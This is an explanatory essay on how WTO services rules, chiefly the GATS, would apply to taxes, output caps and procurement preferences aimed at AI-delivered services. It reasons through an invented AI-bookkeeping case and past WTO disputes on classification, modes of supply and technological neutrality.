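# How international trade law would treat taxes and limits on AI-delivered services

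## The measures states are considering and the trade rules they meet

International trade law consists mainly of treaties in which states agree how to treat one another's goods, services and companies. The World Trade Organization (WTO), a Geneva body with 166 members, administers the most widely accepted of these treaties. Its treaty on services, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), has been in force since 1995. The GATS applies to any government measure "affecting trade in services", although its text does not mention artificial intelligence. Governments are now considering taxes, limits and purchasing rules for AI that would affect much of this trade.

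An AI-delivered service is work such as bookkeeping, translation or customer support that an AI system performs and a company sells. The GATS gives rights to the services and "service suppliers" of other members, and a supplier has to be a person, meaning a human being or a legal entity such as a company. The company that sells the service is therefore the supplier, however much of the work the AI system does.

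When a shopkeeper in Lisbon subscribes to a bookkeeping system that a Canadian company runs on servers in Toronto, a service goes from Canada to Portugal, even though nobody travels and no parcel passes through customs. Trade lawyers have long been used to this kind of trade, which they call cross-border supply. The International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide*, written for American exporters, gives the example of an architect in the United States whose client is abroad. The plans would still go from one country to another if an AI model drew them up.

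Exports of digitally delivered services, which suppliers sell across borders through computer networks, reached $5.26 trillion in 2025, according to the WTO's *Global Trade Outlook and Statistics* (2026). That was 10% more than the year before and 15.2% of all world exports of goods and services. The WTO's *Services bodies discuss digital payments, LDC participation and trade trends* (2026) puts digitally delivered services at 55% of services trade. Nobody has measured the AI part of this trade well. The total includes banking, insurance, software and consultancy of every sort, and trade statistics show what firms sell, regardless of how they produce it.

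To estimate trade in services that involve AI, the WTO combined surveys of AI use in European firms with data on what those firms export. By this estimate, which the WTO labels experimental, the European Union exported over $525 billion of "AI-enabled" services in 2024, up from $230 billion in 2022. In "other business services", a category that includes professional work, the AI-enabled share rose from 10.4% to 18.2%. "AI-enabled" is much broader than "AI-delivered" because it includes firms whose human staff merely use AI tools, so the total probably far exceeds the exports that AI systems produce largely by themselves. But balance-of-payments statistics leave out what companies sell through branches and subsidiaries in the customer's country, which made up 58% of services trade in 2017, according to figures that Nordås (2021) reproduces in *Services Trade Governance in the Digital Economy*.

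### Taxes, limits and preferences

Chen (2025), in *AI, Job Displacement, and the WTO*, expects governments to respond to AI-driven job losses with prohibitions, import restrictions, tariffs, safeguards (temporary barriers against a harmful surge of imports) and subsidies. Chen, a law professor in Taiwan, argues that WTO rules forbid many such measures or leave their legality unclear, and wants the rules loosened to help workers. This list covers only responses to job losses, but governments also want revenue from AI and, in some cases, less dependence on foreign technology. Most of the measures they are considering fall into three groups.

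Taxes raise the price of AI or take a share of what its sellers earn. Lawmakers in the United States have introduced bills to tax AI, and Brookings' *Taxing artificial intelligence* (2026), by Elena Patel and Aparna Mathur, discusses the current proposals. One option is a token tax, which would charge for the units of text or data that a model processes or its provider sells. Another is a digital services tax, such as the one France adopted in 2019, which falls on the revenue that large digital companies earn from users in the taxing country.

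Limits restrict how much work AI may do or what kind. For example, Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that bars companies from offering therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it, so a chatbot cannot act as the therapist. Other rules would reserve part of a job for people or cap the share that AI may do. The GATS covers measures by regional and local governments, including states such as Illinois, as well as those by national governments.

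Preferences steer business towards domestic providers through public purchasing or subsidies. For example, the European Union's cloud and AI proposal would favour European providers in some public purchasing. Unlike most taxes and limits, preferences explicitly distinguish between providers by nationality. A tax or cap may apply to every AI provider on the same terms and still fall mostly on foreign companies, because the leading AI companies are in a handful of countries.

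### How the GATS works

The GATS has no general definition of a service. It covers services in any sector, except those that governments supply neither commercially nor in competition with other suppliers, and it defines *trade* in services by four modes of supply. According to the WTO's introduction to the agreement, the mode depends on where the supplier and consumer are at the time of the transaction. The modes apply to the Canadian company and its Portuguese customer as follows.

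| Mode of supply | How the service reaches the customer | AI bookkeeping from Canada |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cross-border supply | From one member's territory into another's | The shopkeeper in Lisbon uses a system that the company runs in Toronto |
| 2. Consumption abroad | The customer is in the supplier's country | The shopkeeper buys and uses the service during a stay in Toronto |
| 3. Commercial presence | The supplier sets up in the customer's country | The company opens a subsidiary in Lisbon and sells from there |
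| 4. Presence of natural persons | People travel to supply the service | The company sends an engineer to Lisbon to install the system |

States make separate promises for each mode, so a company may have firm rights to sell over the internet but none to open an office, or the reverse. AI-delivered services fall most naturally under mode 1, and next under mode 3, since a large AI company will often sell through local subsidiaries. Mode 4 covers only "natural persons", meaning human beings, so a state's promises about visiting professionals don't apply to an AI system, even one that does everything a visiting bookkeeper would do.

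A few duties bind a WTO member in every sector, even where it has promised nothing. UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, names transparency and most-favoured-nation treatment as the most notable. Transparency requires a government to publish its measures on services trade. Most-favoured-nation treatment, in Article II of the *General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS)*, requires it to give the services and suppliers of any other member, "immediately and unconditionally", treatment no less favourable than it gives to like services and suppliers of any other country. A state that let in AI legal advice from Japan but blocked the same advice from Brazil would have to justify the difference, even if it had never promised to open its legal market. Members could list exemptions from this duty, and they had submitted 61 lists by the time the agreement was signed in April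 1994.

Article II regulates only how a state treats foreign suppliers relative to one another. Two other commitments determine whether the state must let them in and whether it must treat them as well as its own suppliers. These commitments apply only in the sectors the state has chosen to open.

Market access, in Article XVI, is a promise not to use certain kinds of limit. The list is closed and has six entries:

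- limits on the number of suppliers
- limits on the total value of transactions or assets
- limits on the number of service operations or the quantity of output
- limits on the number of people a sector or supplier may employ
- requirements to use a particular legal form, or a joint venture
- caps on foreign shareholding

The first four cover quotas and economic needs tests, under which the authorities admit a supplier only if they judge that the market needs one. Roy, in *The Scheduling of Specific Commitments Under the GATS*, summarizes the article as the absence of "quota-type and similar restrictions". Only a measure on the list can breach Article XVI, regardless of how much other measures hurt foreign sellers. A listed measure can be a breach even if it does not discriminate. For example, a state that has promised full market access may not limit the number of accountancy firms, even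 if the limit treats its own nationals and foreigners alike.

National treatment, in Article XVII, has no list of forbidden measures, and Nordås calls it all-encompassing for that reason. Any measure that affects the supply of a service, including a tax, a licensing rule or a subsidy, can breach it if it treats foreign services or suppliers less favourably than like domestic ones. Identical rules count as less favourable treatment if they shift the conditions of competition in favour of domestic services or suppliers, and different rules are acceptable if they do not. The test therefore requires a comparison, and a case can depend on whether an AI service is compared with another AI service or with a human professional.

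Neither promise obliges a state to deregulate. The agreement recognises governments' right to regulate services and introduce new rules, so a state that has opened its accountancy market may still demand qualifications, audits or data security. In sectors where it has made promises, a state must apply its general rules reasonably, objectively and impartially.

### How to read a schedule

A member records its promises, called commitments, in a schedule. The *Guide to Reading the GATS Schedules of Specific Commitments* (1997) counts 95 schedules at the signing and states that they are integral parts of the agreement. A schedule therefore has the same force as the agreement's articles.

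A schedule has four columns. The first describes the sector, often with a number from a United Nations product classification. The second lists the limits the state keeps on market access, and the third lists those it keeps on national treatment. The fourth records any extra promises on matters such as qualifications or licensing. The second and third columns have separate entries for each of the four modes.

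"None" in a schedule is the fullest commitment a state can make, because the column lists limitations and the state is keeping none. "Unbound" means the state has committed to nothing for that mode and may introduce any restrictions that respect the duties applying in every sector. A state can also make a partial commitment by writing out the restriction it means to keep. For market access and national treatment, a sector missing from the schedule is treated like one marked "unbound" throughout.

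Roy's sample entry, for hotels and restaurants, has all three in a single column. Under market access, mode 1 reads "Unbound*", mode 2 reads "None", and mode 3 has a condition on the admission of new hotels. The asterisk marks cases where the state thought supply in that mode was technically impossible, as it is for a hotel bed supplied from abroad. The *Guidelines for the Scheduling of Specific Commitments*, the WTO's instructions for drafting schedules, treat this as a separate case and include a model schedule for an imaginary "Country X".

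Many schedules also open with a horizontal section, whose limits apply to all the sectors that follow. Even if the entry for accounting is "none", a reservation about subsidies or land in the horizontal section may still apply.

The sector-by-sector design suits AI poorly because, as Chen observes, a general-purpose technology cuts across the categories used to organise schedules. No schedule from the 1990s has a line for "artificial intelligence". A tax on all AI services would affect accounting, translation, advertising, medicine and dozens of other sectors, and the state may have made extensive commitments in some of them and none in others.

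### The order of the legal questions

When one government believes that another has broken these rules, it can ask the WTO to set up a panel, normally three specialists who hear that one dispute. Companies cannot bring cases themselves, so an AI provider has to persuade its government to act. The panel examines only the claims that the complaining government makes. For an AI measure the full run of questions would be roughly this:

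1. Is there a government measure that affects trade in services, and in which mode do suppliers provide the service?
2. What is the customer buying: a good or a service, and if a service, from which sector?
3. Does the measure treat the services or suppliers of one member worse than like ones from another country, without a listed exemption?
4. Did the state make a commitment for that sector and that mode, and what limits did it keep?
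5. If it promised market access, is the measure one of the six kinds that Article XVI forbids?
6. If it promised national treatment, does the measure treat foreign services or suppliers less favourably than like domestic ones?
7. If the measure breaches a rule, does an exception excuse it?

The complaining government has to prove the breach, and the defending government has to prove that an exception applies, for instance that the measure is necessary to protect public morals or human health. If no exception applies, the panel recommends that the state bring its measure into line with the agreement. Enforcement against states that decline has weakened badly since the WTO's appeals body stopped working in 2019.

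Panels rarely spend long on the first question. In a 1997 ruling on the banana trade, the appeals body read "affecting" broadly, so a measure can fall under the GATS without mentioning or targeting trade. The fourth question matters much more, because if the state made no commitment, the fifth and sixth do not arise and the complaining government can invoke little besides most-favoured-nation treatment.

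With AI, governments are most likely to disagree on the second and fourth questions. Nordås notes that the GATS neither explicitly includes nor excludes digital trade. Scholars argue that commitments are technologically neutral, meaning that they cover a service whatever technology delivers it. Some WTO members, particularly developing countries, reply that digital services are new and that nobody made commitments on them. No panel has ruled on a tax or limit aimed at AI-delivered services, and the WTO reports no complaint about one from its services council's meetings of 30 November to 4 December 2026. Members raised concerns at those meetings about cybersecurity rules in China and Viet Nam, Indian measures on mobile applications, and two measures the European Union is considering, on cybersecurity and industrial acceleration. Most of the law on AI measures therefore has to come from the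 treaty's wording and from rulings about older services.

### An example: AI bookkeeping in country A

An invented case makes the questions easier to follow. Countries A and B are both members of the WTO. The part of country A's schedule that matters, for services supplied from abroad, reads:

| Sector | Mode | Limitations on market access | Limitations on national treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping services | 1 | None | None |
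| Legal services | 1 | Unbound | Unbound |

Country A has made a full commitment on cross-border bookkeeping but none on cross-border legal work. It has no horizontal limits that apply to either entry and no exemptions from most-favoured-nation treatment.

A company in country B sells AI bookkeeping over the internet to small businesses in country A for $40 a month. A local accountant charges $400 for the same work. The company has no office or staff in country A, so all its sales there fall under mode 1. Local accountants are losing clients, and the government of country A is considering three measures.

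The first measure is a 10% tax on AI bookkeeping. It would apply to all providers, domestic or foreign, but not to the accountant's fee. If the company passed on the whole tax, its price would rise from $40 to $44.

Under the second measure, AI may prepare at most 30% of the bookkeeping filings made in country A in a year, and people must prepare the rest. The rule does not distinguish between domestic and foreign AI.

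The third measure is a purchasing rule. Ministries, schools, hospitals and other public bodies that want AI bookkeeping would have to buy it from a company based in country A. Private businesses could still buy from any supplier.

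## Whether AI output is a good or a service, and which kind of service

A panel would have to decide what the company in country B sells before it could judge country A's three measures. The $40 a month might pay for a good, for bookkeeping or for the use of a computer, and country A has different obligations in each case. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Soprana, 2022), a doctoral thesis on AI and trade law, lists the classification of AI-powered services among the factors that affect how far the GATS restricts governments' AI policies.

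### Good or service

Goods are covered by a separate treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Its main obligations apply to all products, whereas under the GATS each state chooses the sectors in which it must grant market access and national treatment.

| Subject | If AI output is a good | If AI output is a service |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment with domestic competitors | A duty for every product | A duty only in committed sectors |
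| Quotas and import bans | The GATT forbids them in general, with exceptions | The GATS forbids them only where the state promised market access |
| Tariffs | The state may charge them up to the ceiling in its tariff schedule | Services have no tariff schedules |
| Subsidies | Detailed rules apply | Hardly any rules apply |

Classifying AI output as goods would help AI exporters most in countries that promised little on services. For example, a country that wrote "unbound" for legal services from abroad may keep foreign legal advice out. If AI-drafted contracts were goods, that country would have to treat foreign ones the same as domestic ones, although it never agreed to open its legal market.

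*Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade* (2026), an article in the *Journal of World Trade*, calls a general "goods" label for generative AI "legally and strategically untenable" and instead analyses national AI rules as measures on services. It treats classification as a strategic choice because the applicable treaty affects which national rules a government may keep.

The treaties offer good grounds for not classifying AI output as a good. Tariff schedules follow a customs code for physical things, which has an entry for electricity but none for AI output sent from a server. Translation by a human is clearly a service, even though the customer receives a finished file that can be stored and passed on like a book, and an AI translation arrives as the same kind of file. Classifying AI output as a good would also undo the bargain in the services schedules, because every "unbound" entry would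 lose its effect as soon as an AI system did the work.

Labeling all AI a service would also be wrong, because the chips and servers that run AI are goods, and so is a car with a built-in driving system. The World Economic Forum's *ChatWTO* (2024), a paper on generative AI and trade rules, notes that WTO subsidy rules cover the semiconductors behind AI but not the AI service. Chen concludes that the division between goods and services suits AI badly because AI blurs the boundary. But the division is less rigid than that. In the 1997 banana case, the appeals body accepted that one measure can fall under both the goods and services treaties if it affects a product and also the service of distributing it. A tax on robots that come with a monthly AI subscription might have to satisfy both.

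### Downloaded model weights

A model that the customer downloads is hard to classify as a good or a service. Some developers let customers download a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The customer then has a lasting copy that works without further help from the developer, so the transaction looks more like buying a product than hiring a bookkeeper.

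A developer that ships the weights on a drive probably exports a good, because the drive is a physical product. Another 1997 ruling, on magazines, supports this. Canada had taxed the advertising in certain magazines and argued that the GATT did not apply because the tax concerned advertising services. The appeals body replied that a magazine's articles and advertisements may both resemble services, but they combine into a physical product.

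Nothing physical crosses the border in a download, and WTO members have disagreed about how to classify such products since the late 1990s, when the European Union maintained that electronic deliveries are services and the United States wanted to keep open the option of treating them as goods under the GATT. United Nations statisticians classify such products by whether they come on a physical medium. *Central Product Classification Ver. 3.0 Update on Revision Process* (Russo, 2024) lists printed directories as goods, in class 3223, and online directories as services, in class 84313. By this approach, downloaded model weights would be services, but statistical practice does not bind a WTO panel.

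More importantly, a download changes who supplies the bookkeeping. If a firm in country A downloads a model from country B and sells bookkeeping with it, that firm is the supplier and the bookkeeping never crosses a border. The developer in country B has sold software or a licence. A cap on AI bookkeeping would still hurt the developer by reducing demand for its model, but to challenge the cap, its government would need a commitment from country A on software services. Country A's commitment on bookkeeping from abroad would not help.

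### The sector list of 1991 and the codes behind it

Once a panel has decided that the customer is buying a service, it has to identify the sector. Members were free to describe sectors in their own way, but most schedules follow the WTO's *Services Sectoral Classification List* (1991), which trade lawyers call W/120 after its document number. The GATT secretariat drew it up for the negotiations that led to the GATS, and its covering note of 10 July 1991 allows for later changes. Peng, in *Data-Driven Platform as Service*, a study of how the GATS applies to online platforms, counts 160 subsectors in the list.

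W/120 gives little more than the names of the sectors. For detail, most entries refer to a code in the United Nations' *Provisional Central Product Classification*, also of 1991, which has notes on what each code covers. When a member copies the code into its schedule, the note becomes evidence of what it promised. The *Services Sectoral Classification List* has these entries for bookkeeping and the services nearest to it:

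| Entry in W/120 | UN code |
|---|---|
| Legal services | 861 |
| Accounting, auditing and bookkeeping services | 862 |
| Taxation services | 863 |
| Medical and dental services | 9312 |
| Software implementation services | 842 |
| Data processing services | 843 |

A bookkeeping system that also fills in the client's tax return falls under two of these entries. The notes on computing are so old that they list "key punching" under data entry. The drafters found "no clear distinction" between time-sharing and data processing, but gave each its own code. The United Nations has since revised the classification several times, but this has not changed the WTO schedules.

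A service belongs under only one heading, because otherwise a state could have both promised to open a market and reserved the right to close it. Newer services are hard to classify this way. Peng reports that after China blocked Google, commentators argued over whether a search engine provides data processing, database services, advertising, online information retrieval or something else, and that Google fit none of the definitions perfectly. When the United States moved to ban downloads of TikTok and WeChat in 2020, China claimed that American commitments on five kinds of service covered the two apps. Neither dispute led to a panel ruling.

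### Accounting or computer services

The case for calling AI bookkeeping a computer service rests on how the company produces it. The United Nations notes on code 843 cover data processing, tabulation and "computer calculating services", including when customers buy these from a service bureau, a firm that processes other companies' data on its own machines. The company in country B also processes its clients' data on its computers and sends back the result.

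The case for classifying the service as accounting is that the client receives a set of books. Under the UN classification's rules for doubtful cases, a specific description takes priority over a general one, and a service that combines several others is classified by the one that gives it its essential character. "Bookkeeping" describes this product more specifically than "data processing", and few businesses would pay for the processing if it didn't produce books.

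Some European Union trade agreements explicitly separate computer services from the content or core services that companies deliver through them. The agreement with South Korea, for instance, contains an understanding on computer services that defines division 84 of the UN codes broadly, to include software, data processing, storage and hosting. But it treats these only as "enabling" services. In its example, a bank's web hosting is a computer service, but online banking is not. By the same logic, country A's businesses are buying accounting, even though the servers and software in country B provide computing.

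The understanding binds only the parties to agreements that contain it. The European Union and several other members circulated a similar text at the WTO in 2007, but the full membership never adopted it. A panel could still find the reasoning persuasive, and statisticians reason in a similar way. The Australian Bureau of Statistics excludes payroll accounting from its computer services category even when the supplier delivers it by computer, and classes it by "the nature of the service rendered". Russo reports that the UN class of a financial technology service does not depend on whether it is delivered digitally or in person. Willemyns (2021), in *Classification of Digital Services within the GATS Framework*, also discusses a focus on outputs in GATS classification. Finished AI bookkeeping is therefore more likely to count as accounting, although no panel has decided the point.

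Suppose the company in country B instead sells access to a general model, charging by the token, and an accounting firm in country A builds its own bookkeeping product on it. The accounting firm decides what the product does, sets the price and answers to the clients. The company in country B supplies only an input, which looks much more like data processing than accounting. The same model can therefore be part of an accounting service or a computer service, depending on what its owner sells.

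The European Court of Justice has used a comparable test for platforms, as Peng describes. It classed Uber as a transport service because Uber had decisive influence over the terms of the rides. It classed Airbnb as an information service because hosts could let their rooms without it and it had less control over the transactions. These rulings interpret EU law, not the GATS, but they suggest that a panel might ask whether an AI company controls the finished work or only provides a tool that another business uses.

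Under the WTO's scheduling guidelines, a commitment on one service gives no right to supply uncommitted services that go into it. A state that opens bookkeeping to foreign companies does not thereby open data processing to companies that sell it separately. It is less clear whether the state could admit a foreign bookkeeping company and then require it to use domestic AI. There is a strong argument that it could not, because the requirement would leave the commitment with little value for a company whose product is its AI.

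Newer UN codes mention AI but have no category for it. The task team that prepared version 3.0 of the classification considered the question but created no new classes, because of AI's "increasingly ubiquitous application in software products". According to Russo, who chaired the team, the plan was to mention AI in the notes to two existing codes, application service provisioning (83152) and online software (84392). The United Nations' *Draft CPC Ver. 3.0 Explanatory Notes* also mention it under research and development in computer science (81113). A government that prefers the computing label could cite the two software codes, but they fit AI sold as software better than they fit finished bookkeeping, and existing WTO schedules rely on the 1991 codes.

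### China–Electronic Payment Services and the general-purpose assistant

*China–Electronic Payment Services*, a 2012 panel ruling, is the most useful precedent for a service with several parts. The United States complained that China favoured its domestic card network, China UnionPay, over foreign networks such as Visa and Mastercard. When a customer pays by card, the network asks the customer's bank to approve the payment, passes messages between the banks, works out what each bank owes (clearing) and helps them settle. The United States argued that these steps formed a single service covered by China's commitment on "payment and money transmission services". China replied that clearing and settlement came under a separate heading, for financial assets such as securities, where it had made no commitment.

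The panel agreed with the United States about the heading. It called the service integrated because the parts worked together to complete a card payment and customers bought them as a whole. It held that such a combination can fall under a single heading if it forms a distinct service that suppliers sell and customers use as such. The panel was wary of the UN rule of choosing the more specific description, because it could not readily tell which description was more specific. Even under that heading, the panel found that China's market-access commitment covered foreign companies established in China but not supply from abroad.

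The 2012 ruling fits AI bookkeeping well. The system reads receipts, sorts transactions, adds up totals and drafts accounts to produce one result. A panel that followed the ruling's reasoning would classify all these steps as bookkeeping, even if some would count as data processing when sold alone.

A general-purpose assistant is harder to classify. Suppose the company in country B starts selling an assistant that keeps books, drafts contracts and answers medical questions for a single monthly fee. Chen imagines a similar platform that works in transport, finance, law and health care.

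A panel might nevertheless treat the assistant as one integrated service, since customers pay one price for one product. It would then have to classify the whole service under one heading, and probably only the headings for computer services are broad enough. The results would be odd. A state that had opened data processing, as at least 77 countries have, might also have opened its market to legal and medical advice from AI. A bookkeeping company could lose its rights under an accounting commitment merely by adding features to its product.

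Classifying the assistant's functions separately makes more sense. A card payment fails if any step is missing, but the assistant can keep books without answering medical questions. On this reading, the assistant is a bundle of services that share a model and a price. This preserves the choices that states made sector by sector. In country A, the company could rely on a full commitment when the assistant keeps books but would have no commitment to rely on when it drafts contracts.

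It would be difficult to apply, though. In one message, a client might ask about an invoice, the contract behind it and the tax due on it, and a single fee would cover all three answers. If country A taxed the whole subscription, a panel would have to decide how much of the tax fell on bookkeeping. A related problem arises when businesses build AI into existing services. When a financial or media company uses generative AI, for example, the World Economic Forum finds no straightforward answer to whether the obligations for financial or media services would apply to the output.

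### Supply from abroad or consumption abroad

Country A's promise on bookkeeping covers mode 1, so the company in country B also needs its sales to count as mode 1. Lawyers have long disputed which mode applies to online services. A user typically logs on to a website that the AI company runs, and the World Economic Forum observes that one could therefore say the customer has travelled to the supplier. That would make the sale mode 2, consumption abroad. The Forum's paper also suggests that AI services may require members to consider a new mode.

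The dispute matters because states often made different promises for the two modes. A state has little reason to stop its citizens from consulting a lawyer while they are in another country. Suppose country A therefore wrote "none" for legal services under mode 2 but "unbound" under mode 1. If logging on counts as travel, country A has opened its market to online legal advice without intending to.

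Mode 1 is the better reading for most AI services, since country A's businesses are at home when they use the service. In a dispute over American limits on internet gambling, the panel treated online supply from Antigua as mode 1 and ruled in 2005 that mode 1 includes every means of delivery, from post to the internet. WTO members have never formally settled the question for all online services, so a government could still argue for mode 2.

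An AI company may also now have firmer rights when it sells from its home country (mode 1) than when it opens a branch or subsidiary abroad (mode 3). Peng reports that about 30% of members' market-access commitments for mode 1 have no limitations, compared with 15% for mode 3. In the early 1990s, negotiators considered cross-border supply insignificant for most services, so they had little reason to restrict it.

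### The company as supplier

A supplier has to be a person or a legal entity, so the company in country B would remain the supplier even if no employee looked at the books. That could change if a country let AI systems register as legal entities, because the treaty's definition of a legal entity depends on national law.

A company's nationality does not always determine where its service comes from. The World Economic Forum asks whether the origin of generative AI is the location of the servers, the headquarters or the user. Under the treaty, origin depends on the territory from which the supplier provides the service for mode 1, and on who owns or controls the local company for mode 3. Neither test depends on the user's location, but the treaty does not specify whether a mode 1 service comes from the servers or from the office that runs them.

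This could matter if the company in country B rented servers in a country outside the WTO. Members may deny the benefits of the GATS to a service that comes from a non-member's territory, and country A could argue that the bookkeeping came from the country where the servers are.

Mode 4 covers only human beings, so country A also cannot use its limits on foreign staff to keep the AI system out. If country A had reserved the right to admit at most 500 foreign bookkeepers a year, for example, that limit would not apply to a service delivered over the internet, even if the system did the work of 5,000 bookkeepers.

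Treating AI output as a service supplied from abroad favours AI companies, because states have generally promised less on visiting workers than on any other mode of supply. A bookkeeper who moves to country A needs permission to enter and work there. An AI system run from abroad needs no such permission, and its owner can invoke country A's promises on supply from abroad in the sectors they cover. The same promises apply to a human bookkeeper who works remotely from country B.

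### What the label decides for country A

Suppose that country A's schedule has no entry for computer services. Country B's rights then depend on the label.

| What the company sells | Country A's schedule | What country B can invoke |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping from abroad | "None" in both columns | Market access and national treatment |
| Data processing from abroad | No entry | Only the duties that apply in every sector |
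| Legal advice from abroad | "Unbound" in both columns | Only the duties that apply in every sector |
| A model on a drive | The schedule of services does not matter | The GATT, including its duty of equal treatment |

If the company sells bookkeeping, country B can challenge the 10% tax and the 30% cap under both promises, although it would still have to prove a breach. If the company sells data processing, country B has little basis for a complaint unless country A treats another country's AI services better. Country A would therefore argue that the service is data processing, and country B that it is bookkeeping. In a dispute with a state that had opened computer services but not accounting, the complaining country would argue for data processing and the state for bookkeeping.

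A panel would not have to accept the wording of a national law, but Country A will also struggle to convince one that the product is not bookkeeping when its own laws regulate it as bookkeeping. Country A calls the product "AI bookkeeping" in its tax, and its cap counts the filings that AI prepares alongside those that accountants prepare.

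## Whether promises made in the 1990s cover AI

Even if a panel accepts that the company in country B sells bookkeeping, country A can still argue that its promise covered only bookkeeping done by people. When its negotiators wrote "none" beside bookkeeping in the 1990s, they had human bookkeepers in mind, since nobody could then keep a client's books without employing one. Country B would answer that commitments are technologically neutral.

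The principle of technological neutrality comes from WTO meetings in the late 1990s, and no article of the GATS states it. Smith (2017), in *Technological Neutrality*, reproduces minutes of the services council from December 1998, in which members agreed that the GATS applies to services regardless of the technology used to deliver them. According to the minutes, neutrality also applied to commitments, "unless the schedule specified otherwise". But this was a summary the chairman gave under his own responsibility, not a formal decision. Anuradha (2018), in *Technological Neutrality*, a critical study by a trade lawyer in New Delhi, adds that the council's progress report of July 1999 called neutrality only "the general view", and that some members wanted to examine the subject further. Two later disputes, one about betting and one about recorded music, gave the principle most of its legal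 weight.

### Online betting and the American schedule

Antigua and Barbuda opened the first dispute, *US–Gambling*, on 21 March 2003, according to a WTO summary. It complained that American federal and state laws together stopped its companies from taking bets from customers in the United States. The panel would not treat this "total prohibition" as a measure in its own right, according to the appeals body's report, the WTO's *United States – Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services* (2005). Instead, the panel examined the individual laws, including the federal Wire Act, Travel Act and Illegal Gambling Business Act.

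The American schedule did not mention gambling, but it had an entry for "other recreational services (except sporting)", with "None" under market access for mode 1. The United States argued that "sporting" included gambling, so the exception excluded it. It also argued that it had never intended to bind itself in such a sensitive sector, since it had no reason to let foreigners supply a service that it prohibited at home. *WTO Condemnation of U.S. Ban on Internet Gambling*, a commentary from the American Society of International Law (ASIL), describes both arguments. On appeal, the office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) wrote, "There is no U.S. commitment covering gambling."

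The WTO appeals body found that the United States had made such a commitment. It followed the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which an interpreter starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. If the meaning is still ambiguous, the interpreter may turn to the drafting history. Dictionaries, the rest of the American schedule and other members' schedules all left the meaning open, so the appeals body turned to the documents that negotiators had used to write their schedules.

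The most important was W/120, the sector list of 1991. Its heading "sporting and other recreational services" corresponds to group 964 of the UN codes, which has two parts:

- 9641, sporting services, such as organizing sports events and running sports facilities
- 9649, other recreational services, which include gambling and betting (96492)

By excepting "sporting", the United States had excluded the first part and committed itself on the second, gambling included.

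The United States objected that its schedule contained no UN codes. Most members had copied the codes, and only 17 schedules omitted them. But the American entry followed the structure and wording of W/120 so closely that other negotiators would have expected it to cover the same services. Several American drafts from 1993 had a cover note confirming this. The United States could also have excluded gambling explicitly. Other members, including the European Communities (now the European Union), had mentioned gambling in their schedules, in most cases apparently to exclude it.

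This way of reading a schedule greatly weakens country A's argument about what its negotiators had in mind. Peng writes in *Data-Driven Platform as Service* that a member's intent "is not relevant" to whether it has a commitment on digital delivery. If country A assumed that people would do the bookkeeping, that would count for little unless it had said so in its schedule, or at least in documents that the other negotiators saw.

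Peng notes that the panel relied on the 1999 progress report when it ruled that mode 1 includes every means of delivery. A state can restrict the means of delivery only by writing the restriction into its schedule, so a state with a full commitment may not ban online supply while allowing supply by post.

The WTO appeals body never reviewed this panel finding, which is the best-known ruling for technological neutrality. The United States listed the finding in its notice of appeal but offered no arguments against it, and the appeals body considered only other points, such as whether a complete ban amounts to a quota of zero.

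### Recorded music and generic terms

The second dispute, *China–Publications and Audiovisual Products*, raised the question of time more directly. When China joined the WTO in 2001, it made a commitment on "sound recording distribution services". For suppliers established in China (mode 3), it listed no national-treatment limitations on contractual joint ventures between Chinese and foreign companies. But Chinese rules barred companies with foreign investment from distributing music electronically. The United States complained that these rules broke the commitment.

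China replied that it had opened only the trade in physical recordings. According to Peng, it pointed out that Chinese law on recorded music covered only hard copies during the negotiations, and that the first online music services in China started in the early 2000s. China argued that other members should negotiate for access to the online market, because the GATS provides for states to open their markets gradually, through successive rounds of talks. The United States answered that electronic distribution was a new way to deliver an existing service. On China's view, governments would have to renegotiate their commitments whenever a new technology appeared.

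The panel read the entry as including electronic distribution, and the appeals body agreed in 2009. It reasoned that members make GATS commitments for an indefinite period, and that the terms in China's entry were generic enough that what they cover could "change over time". It drew on its earlier ruling on shrimp imports, where it had read "exhaustible natural resources", a phrase from a 1940s treaty, in light of present-day environmental concerns.

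Peng uses a commitment by Taiwan to show how far this reasoning reaches. Taiwan opened "cellular mobile phone services" when it joined the WTO in 2002. Its negotiators were thinking of second-generation (2G) networks, but they did not write "2G", so the commitment would now extend to 5G. Members wrote nearly all their commitments in similarly general terms, so Peng warns that commitments could be "auto-renewed" from one generation of technology to the next.

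It is less clear how much the state of technology at the time of the promise still matters. *Technological Change and the Timing of GATS Schedules* (2009) recounts that the panel examined, as part of the drafting history, whether companies were already distributing music in non-physical form when China joined. The appeals body put less weight on such facts, at least in that dispute. If a later panel gave them more weight, AI would be in a weaker position than online music, because online music was a young business in 2001, whereas no company in 1994 sold bookkeeping done by a general AI model.

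### From delivery to production

Both disputes were about how a service reaches the customer, and delivering a bet or a song online does not change the bet or the recording. AI bookkeeping can reach the client as a file sent over the internet, just as the work of a human bookkeeper abroad can. It differs in how the supplier produces it, which neither ruling dealt with.

Chen infers that existing commitments "could" cover services delivered by AI. A state's promises of market access and national treatment would then apply to those services in any sector it has committed, even though nobody foresaw AI when the state made the commitment. Chen sees this as a problem because it leaves governments too little room to reconsider their promises in the sectors that AI affects most. But Chen treats AI as one more means of delivery, like the post, the telephone and the internet, and overlooks the difference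 between delivering a service and producing it. Chen's conclusion about coverage is probably still right, for other reasons.

One reason is that Article XXVIII of the GATS defines the "supply of a service" to include its production as well as its distribution, marketing, sale and delivery. So when the 1999 progress report described the GATS as neutral between the technological means of *supplying* a service, this wording was broad enough to include the means of producing it. The council wrote that report for a work programme on electronic commerce, and Anuradha notes that the programme defined electronic commerce to include "production" by electronic means. That definition is modest evidence, because members adopted it only for the programme.

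The gambling panel also made a more important finding. In the WTO appeals body's summary, a member with a market-access commitment in a sector "has committed itself in respect of all services" within that sector. The United States did not contest this finding on appeal either. A panel considering AI bookkeeping would therefore need to decide only whether the product falls within the ordinary meaning of "bookkeeping". The word describes the work of recording transactions and drawing up accounts for a client, and that work kept its name as bookkeepers moved from paper ledgers to spreadsheets and then to accounting software. The term seems at least as generic as "sound recording distribution".

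A rule that depended on the method of production would also be hard to apply. Many human bookkeepers use software that sorts most of a client's transactions automatically. If AI bookkeeping fell outside the commitment, a panel would have to decide how much of the work software may do before the service stops being bookkeeping, and the schedules offer no basis for choosing a threshold.

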